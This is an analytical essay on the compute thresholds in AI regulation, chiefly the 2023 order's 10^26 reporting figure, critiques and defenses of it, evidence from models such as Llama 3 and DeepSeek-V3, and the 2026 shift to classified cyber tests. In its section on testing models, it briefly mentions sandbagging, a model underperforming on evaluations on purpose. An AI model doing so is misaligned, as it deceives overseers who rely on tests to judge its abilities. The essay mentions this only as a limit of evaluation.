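The best clue to the drafters' purpose is how far the threshold was above the training compute of the models of the day. Other outside estimates for GPT-4 were close to the one Stanford HAI used. *Data-Centric AI Governance* lists 2.2 × 10^25 operations. Soon after the signing, Tim Fist, then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a similar figure in an interview with Schneider in *AI Executive Order*. If these estimates were right, the threshold was between four and a half and five times GPT-4's training compute, which fits Alstott's "several times larger".

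The figure of 10^26 was also the first power of ten above GPT-4's training compute. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, which was already on sale, and one of 10^27 would have been nearly fifty times higher than GPT-4's compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. At that pace, a developer would get from GPT-4's level to 10^26 in a little over a year, and to 10^27 in nearly three. Anyone who wanted a round number that would lead to reports on the next generation of models would have chosen 10^26.

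Heim and Koessler also argue that a regulator who set the threshold at 10^25 in 2024 should have concluded that models like GPT-4, and products built on them, already needed oversight, while one who chose 10^26 should have believed that no existing model had worrying abilities, even after fine-tuning and other improvements. The European Union chose 10^25 in its AI Act, which imposes obligations on the most capable models in use as well as on future ones, whereas the American threshold applied only to future models.

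Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for the American approach. GPT-4 could not design a biological weapon, but a later model might be able to, and the leading companies planned to build later models with more compute. The article therefore gives the example of a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people expected GPT-5 to need. The order's figure fits that description, though the article's version would have required tests for dangerous capabilities, which the order did not.

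The order's choice of 10^26 rather than 10^25 also favored small developers, because fewer companies would have to report. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, equated the two thresholds with spending roughly $10 million and $100 million on one training run. He estimated that many companies had spent the smaller sum, but very few American companies had spent the larger. He guessed that Mistral, whose chief executive had signed the letter to Biden, had spent the smaller sum, and predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected.

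### The lower figure for biology

The origin of the 10^23 threshold for biological models is less clear. Two of Alstott's six recommendations dealt with the synthesis of genetic material, and he proposed screening fragments longer than 50 base pairs (the paired units of DNA), but he gave no compute figure for models trained on biological data. Heim and Koessler discuss the threshold at some length but do not say where it came from.

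Bill Drexel, a colleague of Fist's, told Schneider that a biological design tool could in theory be fairly small and still do harm. Such a tool would use far fewer than 10^26 operations, which was a reason to want a lower figure.

The charge of arbitrariness is stronger against the order's biological threshold of 10^23 than against the main threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for biology. For specialised tools, such as those that predict protein shapes, researchers had not established how ability grows with compute, and data quality seemed to matter much more. These tools also took about 100 times less compute to train than general models, so a threshold could catch a large number of developers. Taken at face value, that ratio implies that a biological threshold as far above existing models as 10^26 was would have been around 10^24, ten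 times the order's figure. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that one biological model had already reached 10^23 by July 2024, when no developer had officially reported a general model above 10^26.

### Sinofsky's case against hard limits

Steven Sinofsky made the fullest argument against writing any such number into policy. He wrote on Hardcore Software that his first thought on reaching the technical thresholds was "where the heck did this come from?" He understood that officials would like them because a number gives regulators a clear target, but he argued that most engineers have had to rebuild a system because an earlier programmer wrote a fixed assumption into it, and that many systems failed because they assumed limits the industry soon outgrew.

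Sinofsky imagined officials in the early days of the personal computer who noticed that the largest spreadsheets had 255 rows and concluded that anything longer would be too complex for people to understand. The limit existed because the software stored row numbers in eight binary digits, which can only count to 255. Computers outgrew that limit within a few years, but a rule based on it would have kept it in place. He made a similar point about cars, arguing that it makes sense to regulate miles per gallon and horsepower until someone builds an electric car.

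Sinofsky also predicted that engineers would work around the limit. Programmers routinely get past a fixed limit by adding a layer of software between the program and whatever imposes it. A legal limit would push research in a new direction only because the limit existed. He cited as a precedent the American government's earlier attempt to restrict the number of bits in encryption keys.

Sinofsky's worry about ageing has some support, though mainly from the threshold for computing clusters. The Commerce Department proposed rewriting that definition less than eleven months after the order was issued. Vivek Chilukuri, who worked with Fist and was broadly pleased with the order, shared the worry. In a discussion of international standards, he told Schneider that fixed specifications would "get outpaced within 270 days". Commerce did not propose changing the 10^26 figure. A count of operations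 depends less on current hardware than the networking speed in the cluster definition does.

The analogies are less convincing about workarounds. A limit on key length made the product weaker, and a 255-row limit would have stopped people from building longer spreadsheets. A developer who passed 10^26 operations could continue but had to send the government some information. A company about to spend $100 million on a training run seems unlikely to redesign it to avoid the paperwork, unless the paperwork became much heavier. Sinofsky thought it would, and his prediction about workarounds depends on that.

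### Did the largest companies supply it?

Sinofsky said he had "no idea" where the number came from. His "good guess" was that it came from people who had testified before Congress, wanted as uneven a playing field as possible, and picked numbers that would not get in the way of their own plans.

The guess was partly right, since Alstott had proposed the number in testimony to Congress. But he worked for a research organisation and had earlier served in the White House, and the duties he attached to the number would have fallen hardest on the leading AI companies.

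There is circumstantial evidence of company influence. Employees of three large companies helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*. Some AI labs supported compute thresholds in general, according to the Institute for Law & AI's analysis *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. In his letter, Cruz describes Jason Matheny, who runs RAND, as a member of the trust that oversees Anthropic, citing a company announcement from the day of Alstott's testimony. He also reports that a member of OpenAI's board until November 2023 held a part-time post at RAND, and that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI.

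Cruz was a partisan critic of the administration, and he overstated parts of his case in the letter. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but the foundation's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. But Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic, as the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported. Cruz also claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, though it left out the independent assessment and the duty to protect models from theft. He ended by asking RAND to explain its role in detail, which suggests that he did not know who had chosen the number.

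The documents behind the Examiner's story concern Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser whose previous employer, a research centre at Georgetown University, also depended on Open Philanthropy. Buchanan replied that he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to the President and senior White House staff. The story covers hiring and chip exports and does not mention the threshold. There is evidence that people with ties to Anthropic's funders worked on the administration's AI policy and that RAND helped to draft section 4, but none that a company supplied the figure of 10^26.

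The motive Sinofsky suggests also fits the number badly. A threshold a little over a year ahead of GPT-4 was one that OpenAI and its closest rivals were on course to reach, and it was far above the reach of anyone smaller. The big companies did benefit from a threshold of 10^26 rather than 10^25, because it exempted the products they were already selling. But a drafter who cared only about future models would have exempted those products too, so the exemption doesn't show whether the number was a favour to incumbents or an ordinary policy choice.

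### What a speed limit can and can't excuse

Defenders of the threshold can reply that every legal line is arbitrary at the margin. A driver at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 69, but a speed limit has to be set somewhere. Heim and Koessler give examples from other fields: the US Environmental Protection Agency begins some assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigates further only if it does, while EU law imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. The environmental example is the most similar to the order, because exceeding the threshold leads to further scrutiny and carries no penalty.

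This is a good answer to the complaint that two nearly identical training runs could fall on either side of 10^26. It does not explain why the American and European thresholds differed by a factor of ten. A government needs a reason for a choice that large, and a good one was available in 2023: existing models seemed tolerable and the next ones might not be.

The order also presented its figures as interim and told the Secretary of Commerce to revise them. Fist took this as a request for Commerce to write a better definition. That answers much of Sinofsky's complaint that the threshold would become outdated, since a limit does most damage when nobody can easily change it. A commentary from LawAI argues that any fixed compute threshold will eventually cover too much or too little, possibly both, and that a policy must allow for updates to stay effective. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests a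 formula that would automatically lower the threshold as training methods improved, much as American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold tied to whichever model has used the most compute, which would rise as models grew. The order used neither method and left revisions to the Secretary's judgement.

The order's failure to explain 10^26 did real harm, because it left a future Secretary with no stated purpose to guide a revision and start-ups with no way to predict whether the number would rise or fall. By contrast, the EU's law on platforms ties its figure of 45 million users to a tenth of the Union's population, so anyone can work out when it needs to change. The critics were wrong to suppose that the main threshold was arbitrary, but they were entitled to ask for the reasoning, which the administration could have given in a sentence.

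Developers could check their plans against the published threshold of 10^26 operations with simple arithmetic, using the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), President Trump's order of June 2026 instead directs several agencies and White House officials to develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models, and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Such a test may measure danger more directly than a count of operations does, but developers cannot check their plans against a benchmark they are not allowed to see.

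## Does training compute show how dangerous a model is?

Developers can easily check whether a training run exceeds a compute threshold, but the threshold is only useful if compute is related to the harm a model could do. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, describe three links between the two. Models trained with more compute tend to have a lower loss, meaning they predict text more accurately. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models tend to be riskier, because people can misuse them for worse purposes and more people come to depend on them. Each link holds only on average, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

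Sara Hooker thinks training compute is too crude a measure of risk to use. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that fixed thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. At the time, she headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models. Two of the small models that the essay praises, Command R 35B and Aya 23, came from Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* restated the argument for policymakers.

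Hooker argues in part that to justify a threshold, a government needs to predict which dangerous abilities will appear at which amount of compute, and that nobody can do this well. Scaling laws, the formulas that researchers fit to past training runs, predict a model's loss much more reliably than its particular skills, partly because each data point is a whole trained model and researchers often have fewer than 100 of them. One exception is writing code, which has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Heim and Koessler accept that abilities can seem to improve suddenly, but they see this as a reason to look closely at the largest new models, since nobody knows beforehand what those will be able to do.

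### More ability from the same arithmetic

Developers steadily learn to get more out of each operation. They remove duplicate and low-quality documents from the training data, so that fewer operations go to text that teaches the model little. They also improve the model's architecture and the way the software splits text into tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the successors to Llama 2, reports that a new tokenizer raised the average number of English characters per token from 3.17 to 3.94. Training compute depends on the number of tokens, so roughly the same number of operations now covered 24% more text.

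*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the slow rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, roughly what a well-funded start-up could afford. At the fast rate, it would take 5 × 10^20, less than a hundredth of what Meta used to train the smallest Llama 2 model. If the fast estimates are right, a fixed threshold stops corresponding to the same abilities within months.

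A government that monitored only the largest training runs would not anticipate most algorithmic progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not slow such progress dramatically. Researchers could have developed some of the improvements even under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

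Hooker's evidence that small models are catching up comes largely from a public leaderboard of open models. Over two years, the average score of the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from 38.59% to 77.15%, and a growing number of large models scored below them. But the comparison groups models by their number of parameters, not by the number of operations used to train them, which was the basis of the order's threshold.

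The best-known case of a small model beating a large one shows the difference. Meta released Llama 3 8B in April 2024, nine months after Llama 2. Meta's model card gives 8 billion parameters and over 15 trillion training tokens, so by the usual formula the training compute was

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

The largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, took 8.4 × 10^23 operations to train. Llama 3 8B was a ninth of the size but used 86% as much compute. Meta's reported training time for Llama 3 8B, 1.3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, is consistent with that figure. It works out at 154 trillion operations per second per chip, well within what an H100 can do.

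After fine-tuning, the small model outscored the large one on all five tests Meta used to compare them, often by a wide margin. On HumanEval, which tests the ability to write short programs, it scored 62.2 against 25.6. Before fine-tuning, the large model had scored higher on ten of eleven tests. The table lists the models in order of training compute, with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

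| Model | Parameters | Training compute | MMLU before fine-tuning | MMLU after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.7 | 34.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 53.8 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 66.6 | 68.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 69.7 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 79.5 | 82.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the scores rank in the same order as training compute. The same is true of seven of the eleven tests, and on each of the other four only one neighbouring pair is out of order. Parameter count is a much worse guide, since Llama 3 8B easily beats a 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU. This example therefore counts against the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which would have included Llama 2 70B and left out Llama 3 8B, but it supports the reporting threshold fairly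 well. It also supports Hooker on fine-tuning, because Llama 2 70B lost 17 points on MMLU between the two columns and Llama 3 8B gained two, and neither change could be predicted from the operation counts.

Some of Hooker's other examples are indeed evidence against relying on compute. Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi, also performed worse than Llama 3 8B, though its training took five times as much compute. Its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^24 operations.

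### A thirtieth of the threshold

A harder case for defenders of the threshold came in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture of experts, which means that the software sends each token through a few specialised parts of the model and skips the rest. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

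6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

about a thirtieth of the reporting threshold. Hooker complained that no policy specified how to count a mixture of experts. If one used all 671 billion parameters, the answer would be 6.0 × 10^25, eighteen times higher and still below the threshold. But the order counted operations that the developer had used in training, and a part of the model that the software skips performs none, so the lower figure is the natural reading.

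DeepSeek compared V3 with leading models on 22 measures. V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open-weight model, on 21 of them. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on 20 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 16. The table shows some of these measures, including three on which GPT-4o or Claude did clearly better.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 (inferred) | 3.6 × 10^25 (inferred) |
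| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 88.6 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9 | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimated the two closed models' training compute from their benchmark scores because neither company had published enough for a direct estimate. Using those estimates to judge how well compute predicts benchmark scores is therefore circular. Llama 3.1 405B is a cleaner comparison because Meta published its training compute, and V3 beat it on almost every benchmark with less than a tenth as much. The original GPT-4 is also a cleaner comparison because Epoch AI estimated its compute from the hardware and the length of the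 training run. On a test of open-ended questions, an AI judge preferred V3's answers to GPT-4's about 86% of the time, although GPT-4 was trained with more than six times as much compute.

Epoch AI's method is also evidence that compute and ability are related. When the group checked it on models whose training compute was public, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is quite accurate for a quantity that varies by factors of thousands. However, the method overestimated the compute of an earlier DeepSeek model by a factor of 4.6. Test scores and compute are therefore fairly closely correlated among models of the same period, but an unusually efficient developer's model can be several times off the trend.

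None of the models in the table, including V3, had crossed 10^26, so the order treated them all alike, and V3 did not show that the American threshold had missed a dangerous model. Epoch AI's first estimate above 10^26 is for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, after President Trump had rescinded the order. V3 is stronger evidence against the European Union's threshold of 10^25, because it falls below that threshold yet outperformed Llama 3.1 405B, which exceeds it. The American threshold would have had the same problem once a model well below 10^26 matched one above it.

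### After the main training run

Fine-tuning usually adds little to a model's operation count. Heim and Koessler put it at around 1% of pretraining compute, and the largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14%. DeepSeek used 5,000 of V3's 2,788,000 training chip-hours for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Yet fine-tuning strongly affects how risky a model is. Hooker points out that a threshold treats two models with the same number of operations as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. If the safer model's weights are public, anyone can remove that training.

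Hooker cites the same 2023 study as Heim and Koessler on how much developers can improve a model after pretraining, but they describe its findings differently. Hooker writes of gains "between 5x and 20x" in performance. Heim and Koessler describe the improvement as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, which is what the study measured and a more modest claim. The effect is still large, since at the upper end a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could match an unimproved model at the reporting threshold.

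Heim and Koessler nevertheless recommend counting only pretraining. If a threshold included fine-tuning, every company that adapted someone else's model would have to measure the compute behind its own version and perhaps report it, though fine-tuning would add little to the total. They would prefer regulators to allow for later improvements by setting the threshold lower, perhaps by a factor of ten. They also expect such improvements to help large models at least as much as small ones, so that a small model would seldom overtake one trained with a hundred times the compute. That is plausible for any single technique, but DeepSeek-V3 combined several and gained more than a factor of ten in compute efficiency over a model only five months older.

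In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher" model. To measure the effect, DeepSeek trained two versions of its previous model, one with data from R1, a model that works through problems step by step. The R1 data raised the score on MATH-500 from 74.6 to 83.2 and on a programming test from 31.1 to 37.4. The count of operations used to train the student leaves out those used to train the teacher. The EU's AI law suggests counting the compute a developer uses to generate training data, which would cover producing the teacher's answers but apparently not training the teacher.

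The distilled model also wrote longer answers, averaging 1,510 tokens per mathematics problem instead of 769. This is a small example of a larger shift toward using more compute when someone uses a model, called inference compute, which does not count as training compute. A model can often solve harder problems if the software lets it reason at length, or lets it try many times and picks the best attempt. Epoch AI will not infer the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 from their scores, because extra inference may have changed how scores relate to training compute.

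*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it, which would undermine the whole approach. The paper adds that many methods stop helping after a while, and that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more inference compute might find no use for most of it. One possible fix is a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained in a way that lets them benefit from long reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 might well have come under such a rule.

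*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes adding unusually heavy inference compute to the training total. It also argues that developers have little reason to exploit the gap, because a model that needs far more compute for every answer is expensive to offer to millions of customers. That reasoning fits a company selling a chatbot better than it fits an attacker, who may need only one good answer and can pay a lot for it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also argues for including inference in any measure of performance. But a developer who has to report before or during training cannot know how much inference compute others will later use, especially if they download the weights and run the model on their own machines.

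*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found that all of them base duties on training compute and none on inference compute. It concludes that thresholds remain useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but do not govern anything that happens after training.

### Small models trained on biology

Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM, a model trained on proteins, had already exceeded the order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models by a factor of six, and that several others were within a factor of ten of it. None of them looked much more dangerous than earlier models, so their developers would have had to report for no obvious benefit.

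The order's lower threshold for biological models applied only to those trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. Hooker names Galactica-120B, a general scientific model, and a version of Llama adapted for proteins. Both could work with biological sequences, but the order probably would not have classed either as biological. Users can also paste sensitive biological data into the prompt of an ordinary model with a long context window, which adds no training compute.

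Basing the threshold on general ability instead of compute would not solve this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside inspections of leading AI companies, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. It acknowledges that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field and still score poorly overall. To find such models, a government would need tests for that field or some check on who has access to the data.

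### Hooker's index, and the case for a first filter

Hooker proposed ranking models instead of setting a fixed compute threshold. Each year regulators would examine the top 5% or 10% on an index that combined compute with other measures, such as tests for biological risk. They would compare specialised models with one another, not with chatbots. Governments already use relative measures, and Hooker cites the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income. A ranking would also cover models already in use, which the order did not, and would give new government institutes a predictable amount of work.

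But a model's rank doesn't measure its danger either. The top tenth of new models would face inspection even if every new model were harmless, and if half were dangerous, most of the dangerous ones would avoid it. A developer planning a training run could not know whether the duty would apply, because that would depend on what everyone else released that year. This uncertainty would be a much more serious problem for a start-up than for OpenAI.

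Heim and Koessler defend compute mainly on grounds of timing and cost. A developer can work out the figure before training starts and take precautions, such as better security for the weights, during the run. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. The measure is also hard to cheat, because using less compute with a given method produces a weaker model, whereas a model trained to do badly on a test may keep all its abilities.

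Heim and Koessler do not want compute to determine what a developer must do about a risk. They would use it, as a cheap but crude measure, to decide whom to ask for information, and use more precise and expensive measures to decide on costly requirements. The order mostly worked this way. Heim and Koessler complain that Hooker misrepresents the regulations that use thresholds, and they have a point. Hooker's essay treats 10^26 operations as a boundary between tiers of risk, but crossing it only required a company to file reports, which would have taken some staff time if the company was wrongly included.

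The reply works less well for models below the threshold, because they never reach the second stage of review. Defenders must therefore also claim that new dangers appear first in the models with the most compute. Transformer makes this claim explicitly, arguing that although small models sometimes beat larger ones, the most advanced language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also supports compute as an initial filter, but notes that any fixed threshold will cover more models every year.

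*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that people who believe compute limits who can do frontier research often go on to treat it as a measure of how easily someone could turn a model into a weapon. The paper traces this habit partly to Ben Buchanan, later a White House adviser, who described data, algorithms and compute as a triad and saw compute as the part where the United States had a lasting advantage. The paper is right to separate the two beliefs, but a reporting rule depends only on the first. The objection becomes serious when officials assume that everything below the threshold is safe.

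### Testing the model itself

An alternative to measuring training compute is to measure what a model can do. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described an experiment in which researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes for Firefox that had been published but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is direct evidence about a danger the 2023 order had named, and nobody could have derived it from the number of operations used to train the model.

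Heim and Koessler discuss the weaknesses of tests at length. A tester can show that a model has an ability but cannot easily show that it lacks one, because rewording a request slightly can produce a very different result. Companies can choose tests likely to give favorable results. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Thorough testing takes experts and time, and regulators may lack the staff to do it and the access needed to check a company's results. Most importantly, nobody can test a model before it exists, and forecasts of what it will do are unreliable.

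Heim and Koessler also considered effective compute, which adjusts the operation count for improvements in method. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a quarter of the operations, the effective figure stays the same. This would have accounted for DeepSeek-V3's efficiency. But someone has to decide which performance measure to use when judging whether two models are equivalent, and an outsider would need to know trade secrets to calculate the figure. They think companies can use effective compute internally, but they advise regulators against using it for now.

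The United States has since moved towards testing models. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains no compute figure. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified cyber tests and set the level that makes a model a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. Developers may ask for a decision while a model is under development. If the model qualifies, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for publishing a model.

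The order left much for officials to settle. WilmerHale's client note *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) expected the criteria for a covered model to be a focus of the agencies' work with industry in the following months. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), suggested that the assessments might build on voluntary tests that a government centre already runs with the large developers. Those tests also cover biological and chemical weapons, which the order's definition leaves out, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

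This scheme addresses Hooker's main complaint, since a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations is covered if it is good enough at breaking into computers. It is weaker at finding models to test. Under the 2023 order, a company above the threshold had to report its model, whatever it thought the model could do. Under the 2026 order, the government sees an unreleased model only if the developer offers it. The agency can download an open-weight model and test it thoroughly, but by then everyone else can download it too, and nobody can recall the weights. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended combining the two approaches, with a compute threshold to find unreleased models and tests to judge them.

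The value of such a threshold would depend on how long it takes others to catch up. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, and six or seven months behind in cyber abilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute puts the cyber gap at four to seven months. Suppose a company reports a very large training run, and tests in January show that the new model can write working attacks on common software. Officials would then have until about the summer to get that software repaired before anyone could download a model with similar skills. They could not count on receiving a report about that second model, because its developer might have needed only a fraction of the compute.

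## Would the threshold come to cover smaller and open developers?

Critics who expected the reporting rule to spread had two different possibilities in mind. The Secretary of Commerce could lower the threshold, for example from 10^26 to 10^25, and so cover developers who had been exempt. Or more developers could cross the existing threshold without anyone changing the rule, because computing gets cheaper and models get larger. Tighter limits on the Secretary's discretion would have guarded against the first, but only a rising threshold or an exemption for small firms can stop the second.

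Andrew Ng saw danger in both the falling price of computing and the later stages of implementation, when agencies would turn a short section of the order into detailed rules. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, disliked the order as a move to regulate computing power, which was growing exponentially. With such growth, a fixed limit soon stops applying only to the largest companies, since a training run that only they can afford in one decade may fit an ordinary company's budget in the next.

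Mowshowitz defended the threshold but granted most of this. He agreed that if the government left it at 10^26, it would apply to more and more systems. He thought this would do little harm as long as the duty remained a report, because the developer of a plainly safe system could just list the number of operations, the datacenter and the standard tests. But training methods improve, so 10^26 operations will produce a more capable model each year. He therefore doubted that it would be safe to raise the threshold any time soon and thought it plausible that the government would need to consider lowering it, which gave open developers more to worry about than Ng had.

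Both sides reasoned from exponential growth, but they disagreed about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Computation gets cheaper every year, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to leave small firms alone. But developers also get more capability from the same amount of computation each year, so if the aim is to learn about dangerous models, there is a reason to lower it. The order did not specify which aim the Secretary should put first.

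### What 10^26 operations cost

How soon widening coverage would reach small developers depends on the price of a training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format, and assumes that real training runs achieve between 20% and 60% of the peak. At 40%, a chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so

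4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour,

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours.

A training run at the threshold would take about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days. In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 per chip-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The run would therefore cost about $190 million at the price customers paid, or $245 million at the advertised price. When Biden signed the order in late 2023, it would have cost about $460 million, based on an index cited by IntuitionLabs in which the H100 rented for $6.62 an hour.

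Chips keep improving. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, and so doubles every 1.7 years. If that continues, the number of years until a run of 10^26 operations fits a given budget is

years = ln(190 ÷ budget in millions of dollars) ÷ ln(1.49).

Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% for the yearly growth, which supplies the range in the last column.

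| Budget for the run | Years from late 2026 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.6 | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| $20 million | 5.6 | 4.4 to 7.3 |
| $10 million | 7.4 | 5.8 to 9.6 |
| $1 million | 13 | 10 to 17 |

The growth rate comes from purchase prices and advertised peak speeds, while the $190 million comes from rents, but the two kinds of price have moved together. The H100's rent fell from $6.62 to $2.83 between late 2023 and February 2026 on the index that IntuitionLabs cites, so a dollar bought between 45% and 50% more H100 time each year. The decline has not been smooth. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described clusters as hard to rent, but by late November 2026 The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply.

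The starting figure of $190 million is less certain than the trend. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newer GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. If a developer could turn all of that gain into cheaper training, the starting figure would fall to about $80 million, and every date in the table would come about two years sooner.

Figures from a real small developer, however, would put the dates in the table about five years later. Arcee AI, the San Francisco company that made the open-weight Trinity Large, has 30 people and had raised just under $50 million, according to VentureBeat. It committed $20 million to a single training run. The finished model took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, and at that rate 10^26 operations would cost $1.5 billion. Some of the $20 million may have paid for computing that the formula leaves out. Neurohive's *Trinity-Large-Thinking 400B*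 reports that more than 8 trillion of the model's 17 trillion training tokens were synthetic, meaning that other models had generated them, which also takes computing.

Ng was right that the threshold would come to cover smaller developers, but it would take a long time to reach those with small budgets. On the central estimate, a company that can spend $20 million on a model would reach the threshold in the early 2030s, and a company or university department with $1 million would reach it around 2040. Start-ups with hundreds of millions of dollars from investors would be covered sooner. Whether those count as small is partly a matter of judgment, but they can afford legal advice.

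### Which models have crossed

xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model known to cross the threshold. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26, more than four times the limit. Grok-3 probably crossed the threshold during training, before Trump revoked the order that January, although some accounts conclude that no model had crossed by then. Those accounts seem to be right about models on the market. Epoch AI uses Grok-3 as an example of a run that lasted about 100 days, which at a steady pace would have passed 10^26 after 22 days. Even if xAI had finished training on the last day of February, it would have started by 20 November 2024 and crossed the threshold around 12 December, more than five weeks before the revocation. The reporting duty would have applied to xAI even earlier, because it also covered planned training.

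It is hard to say how many models have crossed the threshold since, because developers stopped publishing their compute figures and the rule that would have required them to report those figures to the government is gone. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reported two public models above 10^26 in April 2025. Epoch AI's list from the middle of that year also has two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but they cannot be the same pair because Claude Opus 4 came out in May. Epoch AI called its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and put the possible range at 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A later Epoch AI table gives no compute figure for Claude Opus 4. It adds Grok 4, from July 2025, at a speculative 5 × 10^26, and leaves the column blank for nearly all the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI still describes Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but runs with undisclosed compute may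 have been larger.

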